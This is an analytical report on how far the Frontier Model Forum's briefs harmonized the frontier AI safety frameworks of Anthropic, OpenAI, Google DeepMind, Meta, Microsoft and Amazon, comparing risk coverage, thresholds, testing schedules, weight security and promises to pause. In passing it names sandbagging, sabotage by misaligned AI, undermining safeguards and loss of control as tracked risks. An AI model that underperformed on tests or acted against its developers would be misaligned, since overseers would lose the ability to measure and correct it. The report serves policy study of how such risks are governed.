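# How far the Frontier Model Forum's briefs harmonized its members' AI safety frameworks

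## The Forum's guidance and the six company frameworks

The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit industry body that works on the safety and security of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day. The news entries in the Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* list date its launch to July 2023, with Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI as its first members. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The membership was the same two years later: Meserole (2026), in *The AI Security Landscape*, named those six companies to a US House subcommittee in June 2026. (Chris Meserole is the Forum's executive director.)

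Each of the six companies has published a safety framework, a set of rules for identifying, testing for and managing severe risks from its most advanced models. In November 2024 the Forum began issuing guidance on what such a framework should contain. Judging how alike the six frameworks have become since then is easier than judging how much of the likeness is due to the Forum.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* page describes it as a 501(c)(6), the US tax category for business leagues. Representatives of the member companies sit on its board, and member fees fund its work. It does not lobby. Its mandates are to identify best practices and support standards, to advance the science, and to help companies, governments and researchers share information. Because the companies that write the frameworks also oversee the body that advises on them, one would expect its advice to stay close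 to what they already accept.

The briefs are not binding, and the Forum does not claim any power in its mission statement to inspect or penalize members. The closest thing it has to leverage is its control over admission. Under the criteria on the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page, a company must publicly disclose guidelines for evaluating and mitigating the risks of frontier models, show that its safety reviews can delay or suspend a release, and commit to three years of financial support. The company decides what the guidelines contain, so it could meet every criterion without following any of the briefs.

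### What a safety framework does

Most frameworks rest on if-then rules, which require a company to take certain steps before going further if a model has a certain dangerous ability. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) is a clear example. Staff first run general benchmarks on the company's most advanced models to look for early signs of such abilities. A model that shows these signs gets a deeper assessment, which rates it low, medium, high or critical for each risk that Microsoft tracks. For chemical weapons, for example, the rating depends on uplift, which is how much the model would add to what someone trying to build one could do without it. Before deploying a model rated high or critical, Microsoft must add safeguards and test again until the rating falls to low or medium.

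The safeguards fall into two groups. Some limit what a deployed model will do, for instance by making it refuse certain requests. Others protect the model weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, because anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's restrictions.

A capability threshold is the point at which the "if" comes true. In its June 2025 report on risk taxonomy and thresholds, the Frontier Model Forum separated this trigger from a later test of whether the residual risk (what remains after safeguards) is low enough for the company to release the model or continue training it. Setting the threshold in advance lets a company avoid paying for heavy safeguards before a model needs them, and leaves it less room to argue itself out of them once they are needed.

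Frameworks cover only a narrow range of risks. According to the Forum's report, they typically address harms that are severe and large in scale, that a model could credibly cause, and that could happen suddenly or be irreversible. The model must also add something that existing tools, such as search engines, do not offer. Bias, privacy and most other concerns fall under the companies' ordinary risk policies.

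### What the companies promised in Seoul

Anthropic published the first of these frameworks in September 2023, followed by OpenAI that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. That same month, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments (the Seoul Commitments) at the AI Seoul Summit, promising to publish such frameworks.

Under this voluntary promise, each company would publish a framework and set thresholds in it, with input from trusted outsiders, including its home government where appropriate. It would describe its mitigations, keep checking that they were adequate, and hold back any model whose risks it could not control. It would also explain how outsiders, if any, helped assess its risks and its adherence to its own rules. According to the Frontier Model Forum, 12 major developers had published frameworks by April 2025, including all six Forum members.

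### The five components

The Frontier Model Forum's main statement on safety frameworks is *Components of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (the Components brief), published on 8 November 2024. The brief draws on the Seoul Commitments, frameworks that members had already published and expert advice, and its footnotes tie the five components to numbered Seoul commitments. It describes the result as a "preliminary consensus among member firms" and says that other approaches might also satisfy the Seoul Commitments. When it was published, three of the six members, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, had not yet published frameworks of their own.

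The brief uses "should" for what the Forum expected of a framework and "may" for options. "Should consider" falls between the two, because it means the Forum expected a company only to think about something.

On risk identification, the Forum advised companies to analyze the dangers that a model's advanced abilities could create in two fields, CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) weapons and cyberattacks. It also advised them to explain how they keep their understanding of those dangers accurate, for example through threat modeling, which systematically traces how a model could lead to harm. The Forum mentioned increasingly autonomous systems only as a risk that may be added later, and conceded that there was no broad consensus on which further risks to include.

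The Forum recommended that a company define clear thresholds for when a model merits heightened safeguards and for when its unmitigated risks would be unacceptable. The company should explain its choice of thresholds and, "as appropriate", disclose what outside advice it took. The Forum described capability thresholds as current best practice, but a company may instead use estimates of how likely or how severe a harm would be, and the Forum treated the choice as a matter for further research. The brief contains no sample threshold that a company could copy.

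The Forum recommends that a framework explain how the company will assess whether a model has reached a threshold, which evaluations it plans, and when and how often it will run them. The Forum's examples of testing intervals are every twofold, fourfold or sixfold increase in relevant capabilities, and the brief gives no reason to prefer one over another. A company may also include a rationale for its schedule, but this is optional. The wording on publishing results is weaker, as firms "should also consider committing to" sharing information about their assessments, with due care for security.

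Under mitigation, a company should describe the safeguards it plans for each threshold, in as much detail as it can without making them easier to defeat, and explain how it will keep checking that they are adequate. It may also set criteria for when a model is safe enough to resume training or to deploy. This part also covers the promise to restrict development and release when safeguards fall short, which the Forum noted was in every existing framework.

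The component on governance has the softest language. A company *may* list its measures for ensuring that its own people comply with the framework, but only where this is feasible and other documents do not already cover them. It should specify oversight mechanisms "as appropriate" and a process for updating the framework, and should consider noting when it will make revisions public. The brief's summary table lists internal compliance measures without the "may", so someone who read only the table would think the Forum expected more than it did. Loose wording matters more here than elsewhere in the brief because outsiders depend on these measures to learn whether a company keeps its own rules.

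### What the Forum published later

The next step was to say more about each component. The main additions of 2025 were:

- **7 February, thresholds.** The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* compares four ways to draw the line: by the computing power used in training, by estimated risk, by capability, and by the outcomes a model could help bring about. The Forum judged capability thresholds the most common and a workable compromise, since computing power is a poor proxy for danger and nobody can yet estimate the risk reliably. The outcome-based approach came from Meta, which had published its own framework four days earlier.
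- **22 April, capability assessments.** This report opened a technical series on putting frameworks into practice. It covers the procedures by which a developer determines whether a model has dangerous abilities.
- **18 June, risk taxonomy and thresholds.** The Forum now counted advanced autonomous behavior as a third area of emerging consensus, next to CBRN and cyber threats. It left open what a company should measure risk against, a fixed past date or whatever other models already make possible.
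- **30 June, mitigations.** The Frontier Model Forum described emerging industry practice in applying protective measures to models and in checking that they work.
- **4 August, third-party assessments.** This report took up outside assessment, which the Forum treats as part of governance.

In 2026 the Forum turned to narrower subjects. Its February report on managing advanced cyber risks was the first in the technical series to deal with a single risk, and it lists the members' cyber thresholds side by side. According to the report, the members agree on two broad kinds of danger: help for non-experts and fully automated attacks. Words such as "significant" uplift still have no settled meaning, according to the report, so each developer has to judge for itself. Shorter briefs through July covered subjects including distillation (training one model on another's outputs), incident reporting,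 the security of AI agents and multilingual testing.

The Forum said in its Components brief that later briefs might describe internal processes for making sure a company adheres to its framework, but no title on the Forum's publication list up to early September 2026 is devoted to that subject.

Meserole pointed Congress to a draft standard on managing the "unique risks" of frontier AI. The draft, INCITS 594, is named after the US standards body for information technology. If adopted, it would be firmer than a brief and could settle details that the Forum has so far only surveyed.

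### The six frameworks and their versions

The companies revise their frameworks at very different rates. Anthropic (2026) lists eight versions up to May 2026, including a complete rewrite in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the ninth, and the newest Anthropic policy in *Published company policies*, an index kept by the research organization METR. Google DeepMind lists four versions. Microsoft's current text came out a year after its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025). OpenAI has gone the longest without a revision. OpenAI (2023) issued a beta version, and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) replaced it sixteen months later.

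| Company | Framework | First published | Latest dated version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | 19 September 2023 | Version 3.4, 8 July 2026 |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | 18 December 2023 (beta) | Version 2, 15 April 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | 17 May 2024 | Version 3.1, 17 April 2026 |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework | 3 February 2025 | Forum quoted its cyber thresholds in February 2026 |
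| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | February 2025 | February 2026 |
| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework | By April 2025 | Forum quoted its cyber threshold in February 2026 |

The Amazon and Meta rows are based on the Forum's publications rather than on version lists from the companies, so either company may have a newer version of its framework.

OpenAI's row may also change soon. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported on 18 August that a rewrite was under way. The reasons were a security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and early evidence that Astra, an upcoming OpenAI model, might reach the framework's critical threshold for cyber capability. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI still assessed the model against the existing Preparedness Framework and concluded that it had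 reached the threshold.

In May, OpenAI (2026) published a "Frontier Governance Framework", which has the same title as Microsoft's framework but a different purpose. It explains how OpenAI's practices align with legal requirements in California and the European Union. The Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks, so it is the proper counterpart to Microsoft's framework. Anthropic also addresses legal requirements in separate documents.

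### Four senses of harmonization

When the Frontier Model Forum introduced its technical reports in April 2025, it gave harmonization as an aim. Harmonized practice, it argued, would set clear expectations about what counts as adequate safety and would allow "meaningful comparisons" between the assurances of different companies. But frameworks can grow alike in several ways, and growing alike in one does not guarantee the others:

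- **Structure.** The frameworks go through the same steps, from identifying risks to governance.
- **Risks.** They cover the same dangers. Two frameworks with identical chapter headings can still differ over whether, say, loss of control over a model belongs in them.
- **Thresholds.** The same level of ability sets off a response. Two companies may both track cyberattack while one acts when its model can help a novice and the other waits until the model can carry out an attack alone.
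- **Obligations.** Once a model crosses the line, the companies must do the same thing. A duty to halt differs greatly from a duty to publish an explanation, even if the same test result triggers both.

The Components brief is mostly about structure. It names two risks, gives no threshold values, and leaves most duties to each company's discretion. By April 2025 the Forum saw a growing consensus on the high-level structure of frameworks but "significant variation" in how companies implemented them. The comparisons the Forum hoped for need more than a common structure. If two companies each announce that a new model is below their cyber threshold, an outsider needs to know where each threshold lies, and what each company would have had to do if its model had crossed it, to compare the announcements.

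## Which risks are covered and where the thresholds lie

The Forum's Components brief says every framework should address cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All six companies have thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, but only Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Amazon have them for everything on the brief's list. OpenAI and Meta have no thresholds for nuclear and radiological weapons, and Anthropic's policy has none for nuclear weapons, radiological weapons or cyberattacks.

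The table below is based on METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which compares twelve companies' frameworks as they stood in December 2025. The rows for Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta use newer texts: version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the renamed second version of its Frontier AI Framework. The Microsoft and Amazon rows come from METR's comparison.

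| | Weapons | Cyberattacks | AI research and loss of control | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Components brief | CBRN | Yes | Possible later addition | Not named |
| Anthropic | Chemical, biological | No threshold | Automated research; sabotage by misaligned AI | No threshold |
| OpenAI | Chemical, biological (nuclear and radiological under research) | Yes | Self-improvement (autonomous replication under research) | Dropped April 2025 |
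| Google | CBRN | Yes | Automated research and misalignment | Added September 2025 |
| Meta | Chemical, biological | Yes | Loss of control, added April 2026 | Not among its three areas |
| Microsoft | CBRN | Yes | Advanced autonomy, including AI research | Not listed |
| Amazon | CBRN | Yes | Automated AI research | Not listed |

### Where coverage grew and where it shrank

Coverage has grown most for AI that does AI research or escapes human control. Anthropic added a threshold for automated AI research only three weeks before the Forum reported, in November 2024, that there was no broad consensus on further risks. By December 2025, five of the six frameworks covered some version of this risk, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Meta's framework did not cover it until April 2026, after the Forum had declared an emerging consensus on autonomous behavior in June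 2025.

The companies do not all define this category the same way. One concern is that AI could speed up AI research until nobody can keep track of the risks. Another is that a model could act against its developer's wishes. Anthropic sets a separate threshold for each. OpenAI sets thresholds only for the first, which it calls self-improvement. It places autonomous replication, sandbagging (doing worse on a test than in real use) and undermining safeguards in "Research Categories", which it studies but has not given High and Critical levels. Meta calls its category loss of control.

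Coverage of the brief's two risks has shrunk. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons into its research categories in April 2025, reasoning that the necessary expertise is classified, fissile material is hard to get, and nobody can fully study the problem outside a classified setting. METR listed CBRN weapons and cyber operations among the risks in version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy. The threshold table in version 3.4 has four rows: two on chemical and biological weapons, one on misaligned AI, and one on automated research.

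Anthropic may still consider cyberattacks and nuclear weapons, even though its table has no rows for them. The table lists only the risks that Anthropic must analyze in its regular risk reports, and the company can add others. It also handles legal definitions of catastrophic risk, such as California's, in separate compliance documents. But its voluntary policy no longer contains a cyber threshold that an outsider could compare with OpenAI's or Microsoft's.

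The clearest disagreement over what a framework should cover is about manipulation. OpenAI tracks a capability only if the harm is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what existing tools allow, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. It concluded that persuasion did not fit these criteria and that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. It kept its rules against political manipulation, but outside the framework. Five months later, Google DeepMind added a critical level to its framework for models whose manipulative abilities could, if misused, reasonably result in large-scale harm.

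OpenAI's later Frontier Governance Framework, written for regulators, lists harmful manipulation as a risk but gives it no tiers like those for cyberattacks and weapons. OpenAI considers monitoring after release a better response than testing before it. If that is right, a capability threshold is the wrong tool for this risk, and Google, which has defined one, is assuming it can measure manipulation well enough before release.

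Companies that list the same risk can still differ over how severe a harm must be to meet their thresholds. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In its document for regulators, OpenAI sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. Anthropic gives no figure and refers to existential threats or "fundamental destabilization of global systems".

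### How each company builds a threshold

The Forum's February 2025 brief on thresholds describes four approaches, of which the members use two. Five members start from capabilities, and Meta starts from outcomes. In practice the two approaches overlap. Meta picks a catastrophic outcome, works out threat scenarios that could lead to it, and identifies the capabilities that would enable each scenario, so its evaluators also test capabilities.

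Meta has also lowered how much a model must contribute to a threat scenario to meet its thresholds. In 2025 the test was whether the model would "uniquely enable" the scenario. Now it is whether the model would "substantially contribute" to it, which a model can do even if the attack was already possible without it. This brings Meta closer to the other companies, most of which ask whether a model's help is "meaningful" or "significant".

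The number of levels varies more. Amazon has only critical thresholds. OpenAI has two levels. High covers capabilities that significantly increase the risk of severe harm by existing routes, and Critical covers those that open a new route "with no ready precedent". OpenAI dropped its low and medium levels in 2025 because they didn't affect its decisions. Microsoft still has all four levels, and its rule for releasing models depends on them. It defines them in words rather than test scores, which it argues is more flexible while the science is at an early stage.

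Google defines a Critical Capability Level as the minimum set of abilities a model would need to cause severe harm along a particular route. In April 2026 it added Tracked Capability Levels, which are lower and cover "significant" rather than severe risks. They apply to CBRN weapons and to automated research and misalignment, but not yet to cyberattacks or manipulation. Google also sets alert thresholds to warn staff that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment.

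Anthropic no longer ranks future models by numbered safety levels. Instead, each row of its table describes an ability and the safety argument a developer should be able to make once a model has it. For misaligned AI, the threshold also depends on how people use the model. It applies to systems that are "highly relied on" and have extensive access to sensitive assets, so the same model could cross it in one organization but not in another.

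All of this wording leaves room for judgment, as OpenAI's first Critical designation shows. A model reaches High for cyber capability if it removes bottlenecks to scaling up attacks, for example by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets". It reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. By the time OpenAI rated Astra Critical, the model had scored 100% on a public test of exploit development. OpenAI suspected that the test had leaked into Astra's training data, so it built a new one from 20 recent flaws. Experts then watched Astra break out of a hardened browser and gain full control of a hardened operating system.

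That is strong evidence of ability, but it is less obvious that a browser and an operating system amount to "many" critical systems, and OpenAI had to decide that itself. The wording may also change in the rewrite that OpenAI announced in August.

### One model under six frameworks

The table shows how each framework would probably classify a new model if the company found that it significantly helps someone with an undergraduate science degree produce a known biological weapon. The wording for Microsoft, Amazon, Google DeepMind's version 3.0 and Meta's first framework comes from METR's December 2025 comparison.

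| Company | Deciding words | Level reached | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | "basic technical backgrounds (e.g., undergraduate STEM degrees)" | Non-novel chemical/biological weapons production | Whether the weapon has "serious potential for catastrophic damages" |
| OpenAI | "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to "novice" actors | High | Whether any science degree is a "relevant" background |
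| Google DeepMind | "low to medium resourced actors" | CBRN uplift level 1, a critical level | Whether the added harm is "at severe scale" |
| Microsoft | "meaningful uplift to a medium-skilled actor's (e.g., STEM education) ability" | High | Whether the graduate is "low-skilled", which could mean Critical |
| Meta | "low and moderate skill actors" | Moderate, high or critical, depending on the help | Whether the help makes a threat scenario achievable |
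| Amazon | "guide malicious actors" | Probably critical, its only level | Whether the result is a "severe public safety" risk |

So all six have a threshold that such a model could plausibly reach, which is closer agreement than the Components brief called for. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft even describe nearly the same person. But OpenAI and Microsoft would label this model High, while Google DeepMind and Amazon would probably label it critical. OpenAI reserves Critical for much worse capabilities, such as helping an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or completing the whole process of making one without human intervention. If OpenAI and Amazon both announced that a model was below their critical thresholds, OpenAI's announcement would therefore be much less reassuring.

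The answers could also differ in less obvious ways. Anthropic asks whether the model helps people make or obtain a weapon *and* deploy it, and Microsoft similarly refers to developing and delivering one, but OpenAI asks only about creating it. A model that helped with production but not deployment could therefore be High at OpenAI and below the threshold at Anthropic. A physics graduate has the basic technical background that Anthropic describes, but might not have the "relevant" background that OpenAI requires.

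Google DeepMind's wording concerns resources instead of education, so a graduate working alone on a small budget would qualify, and a trained biologist with equally little money might too. Meta's first framework described "small cells" rather than individuals, so its evaluators would have had to decide whether what helped one person would also help a group.

The companies also need a baseline to compare the model's help with, and the Forum left that choice open. OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind's version 3.0 used a world without generative AI. A fixed baseline keeps a dangerous model over the threshold even after rivals release equally helpful ones. If a company compared its model with whatever else was on the market, those releases could move the model below the threshold even though it was just as dangerous as before.

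### How much faster research must go

Anthropic and OpenAI put numbers on automated AI research, which makes their thresholds for it easier to compare than their thresholds for weapons. Anthropic's threshold is met if its models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost (within a factor of five), or if there is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress that probably comes from automating research.

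Anthropic defines dramatic acceleration as a doubled rate of progress, or two years of normal progress in one. In its example, the computing power developers use and the efficiency of their algorithms each normally triple every year. Together these give a 9-fold gain in one year and an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in two, so the rate of progress has doubled when a single year brings about an 81-fold gain. Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily be enough, because twice the input may not produce twice the progress.

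The doubling is relative to both the pace Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest pace it has seen without such help over at least three model generations. Automation, rather than more staff or computing power, must also plausibly account for much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to still greater acceleration.

OpenAI sets a higher number for its Critical threshold in self-improvement. A model reaches that threshold if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it helps produce a new generation of models in one-fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024 and that pace lasts for several months. OpenAI gives the example of shortening the step from o1 to o3 to about four weeks. A model reaches the much lower High threshold if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant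 would have in 2024.

Anthropic and OpenAI measure different things, so their numbers can be compared only roughly. If AI made research at both companies three times as fast, and research was set to speed up further, Anthropic would probably have crossed its threshold, but OpenAI would not have met its speed test for Critical. Microsoft's levels for advanced autonomy are qualitative. Google may use records of how much its models speed up its own research, in addition to tests. It reasons that no outside group is likely to put significantly more effort into AI research than Google does, so its own experience should show what the models can do.

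Anthropic has had trouble settling on a definition of this threshold. It introduced the threshold in October 2024 and split it in March 2025 into two parts, automating entry-level research and dramatically accelerating progress. After the February 2026 rewrite, it changed the test again in April, mostly to clarify it, but also made some substantive changes.

In July, Anthropic considered a case in which progress from other sources slows and AI tools make up the difference, so that the overall pace stays the same but is far faster than it would have been without AI. Anthropic decided that this would not count as dramatic acceleration, because the trend might simply continue. The threshold is meant to detect the start of runaway self-improvement. AI could therefore take over a large share of research without triggering the acceleration test, as long as the total pace held steady. The separate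 test for replacing all the researchers would still apply.

### When nobody can tell whether a model has crossed the line

Anthropic has found it harder than it expected to set clear thresholds in advance. In October 2024 it stopped relying on tests specified ahead of time, because they could miss new risks or give warnings too early. It instead required staff to make a positive case that a model was far enough from each threshold. In its 2026 policy, Anthropic writes that it cannot give highly specific detail in advance about which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a line. It also acknowledges that the automated-research threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

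Anthropic has had similar trouble with biology. Its upper weapons threshold of March 2025 covered substantial help for "moderately resourced state programs". Anthropic later replaced that threshold, and in May 2026 it revised the replacement to fit the threat it had in mind more closely. A model now meets the threshold if it can substitute for one of the few hundred leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. The team might have millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programs, and the weapon would have to be capable of harm on the scale of COVID-19 or worse. This is much more specific than the old threshold, but evaluators still have to decide whether a model is as useful as a world-class specialist, and there is no quick test for that.

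OpenAI has run into the same difficulty. Some of its evaluations can rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but a high score does not establish that it has. As a precaution, OpenAI has therefore treated some models as having reached a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. A High rating can mean that testers saw the dangerous ability, or only that they could no longer be confident it was absent.

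Two companies could apply the same wording to the same test results and still disagree if one required proof of danger and the other required proof of safety. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may have very different views of what good risk assessment is. It would prefer that third parties decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are good enough.

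## Testing, safeguards and the promise to stop

A threshold is useful only if the company tests its models in time to notice when one crosses it. The Components brief suggested testing before and during training and again before deployment. Its three example intervals matched rules that members already had, and the Forum did not ask anyone to change. OpenAI's 2023 beta framework called for new tests at every doubling of "effective compute", Anthropic's policy at every fourfold increase, and Google DeepMind's first framework at every sixfold increase.

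Effective compute combines the computing power used in training with the efficiency of the algorithms. Under Anthropic's May 2025 policy, a model has made a fourfold gain if it performs as well as its predecessor would have with four times the training compute. Doubling both the computing power and the algorithms' efficiency would be enough. Anthropic also required full tests whenever six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements had built up. It used a time limit because it had no way to measure those gains. Until October 2024 the limit was three months, but Anthropic found that this pushed teams to test often at the expense of thoroughness.

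Anthropic and OpenAI have since dropped their multiples. Anthropic now promises to publish an assessment of its models' risks every three to six months, and a separate analysis whenever it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analyzed. For a model used only internally, it has 30 days to publish after determining that the model poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research.

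OpenAI tests every frontier model it plans to release, any agent that substantially advances the frontier (even if only its own staff use it), and existing models whose conditions of use change significantly, for example because customers can now fine-tune them. It also tests a model partway through development if its forecasts suggest that the model could pose a severe risk before release.

Google DeepMind's alert thresholds serve much the same purpose as a compute multiple. Microsoft looks for early signs of dangerous capabilities during pre-training, after pre-training and before deployment. Meta typically repeats its evaluations as a model nears the end of training, and Amazon evaluates during training, before deployment and before major updates. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists all six companies as having some commitment on timing. The companies agree on testing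 before release, but not on how much a model may improve before they retest it.

That gap matters because users keep finding ways to get more out of a model after testing ends, so OpenAI treats any one round of tests as a lower bound on what the model can do. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside critique, objects that the purpose of testing is to find an upper bound, which a company can estimate by adding a safety buffer to its results. OpenAI's framework has no such buffer. Anthropic used to require a sixfold buffer but dropped it in October 2024 because it thought the science of evaluation was too immature to say how large the buffer should be.

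### Protecting the model weights

The usual yardstick for protecting model weights comes from a 2024 report by RAND, a US research organization. Each of its five security levels names the attackers that a company should be able to stop:

- **Level 1:** amateurs.
- **Level 2:** professionals looking for easy targets.
- **Level 3:** cybercrime syndicates and insiders.
- **Level 4:** routine operations by leading cyber-capable institutions, such as major intelligence agencies.
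- **Level 5:** the top-priority operations of the most capable of those institutions.

Google DeepMind's framework uses this scale directly. It calls for levels 2+, 3 and 4, and reserves level 4 for automated AI research. Outsiders can therefore see which thieves Google thinks it should be able to keep out, but they can't tell whether it is able to.

Under Anthropic's May 2025 policy, its own standard, ASL-3, should stop criminal hackers, terrorist groups, corporate spies and untargeted state hacking. The policy excludes state programs that single out Anthropic and the ten or so non-state groups with comparable resources. The standard is close to RAND's level 3 for outsiders but weaker for insiders, because Anthropic excluded employees with access to the systems that process model weights. It made that exclusion in May 2025, the same month it first activated ASL-3. It reasoned that the danger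 lay in large numbers of people getting unrestricted access to a model, which was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak (a prompt that defeats the safeguards across many requests) than through theft.

For more dangerous models, Anthropic's current policy recommends much stronger security than Anthropic promises to provide. It suggests that any developer whose model can stand in for top weapons specialists, or automate AI research, will probably need something like RAND level 4. At the weapons threshold, Anthropic itself plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of uses. At the research threshold, it plans "moonshot" security projects and comprehensive logging of its AI development. The May 2025 policy had required, at minimum, protection against state-level thieves for a model that dramatically accelerated research.

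The other four companies are harder to place:

- **Microsoft** comes closest to a RAND level. Its 2025 framework promises that models rated high will have protection against most cybercrime groups and insider threats, which is nearly RAND's description of level 3.
- **OpenAI** requires controls that meet its "High standard", which it describes through principles such as giving each person the least access they need. The critic found it impossible to judge the level of security from principles like these, and wanted OpenAI to list the attackers it plans to withstand, as Anthropic does.
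- **Meta** has limited its promise to measures that are "commercially practicable". No other member's wording makes cost so explicit a reason for doing less.
- **Amazon** promises security measures once a model crosses a critical threshold, but does not tie them to a RAND level.

All the members promise to protect their model weights, but only some specify the types of attacker they aim to stop. Specifying the type reveals little to that attacker, so most members could have been more precise under the Forum's advice to describe safeguards as fully as security allows.

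### Who promises to stop, and when

By the Forum's account, every framework that existed in November 2024 already contained the promise to stop, as did the Seoul Commitments.

A year later, METR found somewhat less agreement in its December 2025 comparison. All six members promised to halt deployment if they lacked adequate safeguards, but Amazon, unlike the other five, did not promise to halt development. The difference matters most for risks that arise inside the company, such as theft of the weights or sabotage by the model, because withholding a model from customers doesn't prevent either.

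METR's count records whether a framework contains the promise to stop, not how easily a company could avoid having to keep it. OpenAI's promise applies only at its Critical level. OpenAI can keep developing a model rated High if security meets the High standard, and it needs safeguards against misuse only before release. Microsoft's 2025 promise is broader and covers any risk that the company identifies under its framework and cannot sufficiently mitigate.

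Two of the five promises to halt development have also changed since METR counted them. In its first framework, Meta promised to stop developing a model that reached its critical threshold if the company could not mitigate the risk. Its April 2026 framework replaced the instruction to stop with "Develop with Mitigations". The practical change may be smaller than it sounds, since the old promise already allowed Meta to continue if mitigation was possible. But the new label implies that mitigation will succeed and omits the old instruction to staff for cases where it fails.

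Anthropic's change was larger. Its May 2025 policy required it to pause training if a new model matched or exceeded one that required ASL-3 security and that security was not yet in place. If no interim measure was good enough, it had to withdraw a deployed model or delete its weights, although it expected this to be rare. Version 3.0, published in February 2026, replaced these duties with a list of what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors and a list of what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic does not promise to follow the industry list on its own.

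Anthropic gave three reasons. First, tests could not show clearly whether a model had passed a threshold, so reaching one did little to persuade other companies or governments to act. Second, governments were putting competitiveness ahead of safety. Third, the strictest safeguards, such as RAND's level 5, which RAND had called "currently not possible", might be impossible for one company to achieve. Anthropic could have kept the old structure by defining its future safety levels so loosely that it would easily meet them, but it decided that this would go against the purpose of the policy.

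### Anthropic's three scenarios

An appendix to the current policy describes three situations in which Anthropic still accepts duties that depend on its competitors. Two involve "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research.

| Scenario | What Anthropic must have evidence of | What it promises | Must it delay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | It has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and no competitor will soon have one | A strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, while it believes it has a significant lead |
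| Competitors have strong safety measures | Every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make a strong argument of that kind | To match or exceed those competitors' overall risk reduction | Yes, until it does |
| General upleveling | A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | A significant effort to match or exceed it | Not necessarily |

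These duties leave a large gap. Suppose that Anthropic and two competitors all have models that can automate AI research, and one competitor is careless. Anthropic is not in the lead, and its competitors do not all have strong safety measures, so neither duty to delay applies. A pause would also hurt Anthropic most, and reduce the total risk least, in a close race like this one.

The definition of "highly capable" leaves another gap. A model that helps amateurs make biological weapons but cannot automate AI research would not trigger either duty to delay, however far ahead Anthropic was. Anthropic's plan to maintain ASL-3 protections would still apply to such a model.

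Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies. The duties to delay require clear or strong evidence about competitors, so Anthropic would usually be free to continue when it is uncertain. In April 2026 it clarified that it may also pause in other circumstances, and it now promises in the policy to "strongly consider" doing so. That describes its intentions honestly, but an outsider could never show that Anthropic had broken the promise.

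### Clauses about what rivals do

Anthropic defended these changes by arguing that the public faces the combined risk from all developers. It said that if one developer paused while others kept training poorly protected models, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that paused might lose its ability to do safety research or influence policy. Anthropic conceded that this had not yet happened, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

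The argument is reasonable up to a point, but every company can make it at once. Each can correctly claim that its own model adds little to the risk from all the others, even if the models together make a catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic partly guards against this by requiring itself to acknowledge when a model poses significant risks in absolute terms, even if the marginal risk (what that model adds) is small. If it uses marginal risk to justify going ahead while the industry-wide risk is high, it must also compare its safeguards with its competitors' and describe what it has done to encourage regulation.

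OpenAI had added a similar clause ten months earlier, in its April 2025 framework. The clause lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable protections. OpenAI must announce the adjustment publicly, and the adjustment must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and share information to support that claim.

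The last condition would prevent two companies that both followed it from repeatedly undercutting each other, because each would have to remain safer than the other. But it requires little if the other developer has almost no safeguards, and several careful companies could all end up only slightly safer than that developer.

The critic partly welcomed the clause, thinking that a public promise to stay safer than a rival was better than the alternative and that the clause might make it easier for OpenAI to admit that its safeguards were inadequate. But the critic did not trust OpenAI to keep the promise, and thought the framework too weak to constrain the company in any case.

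OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel of company leaders, also takes rivals into account when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. It considers four factors, including the baseline risk from other companies' models. The framework does not require OpenAI to tell the public how much that factor affected the group's judgment.

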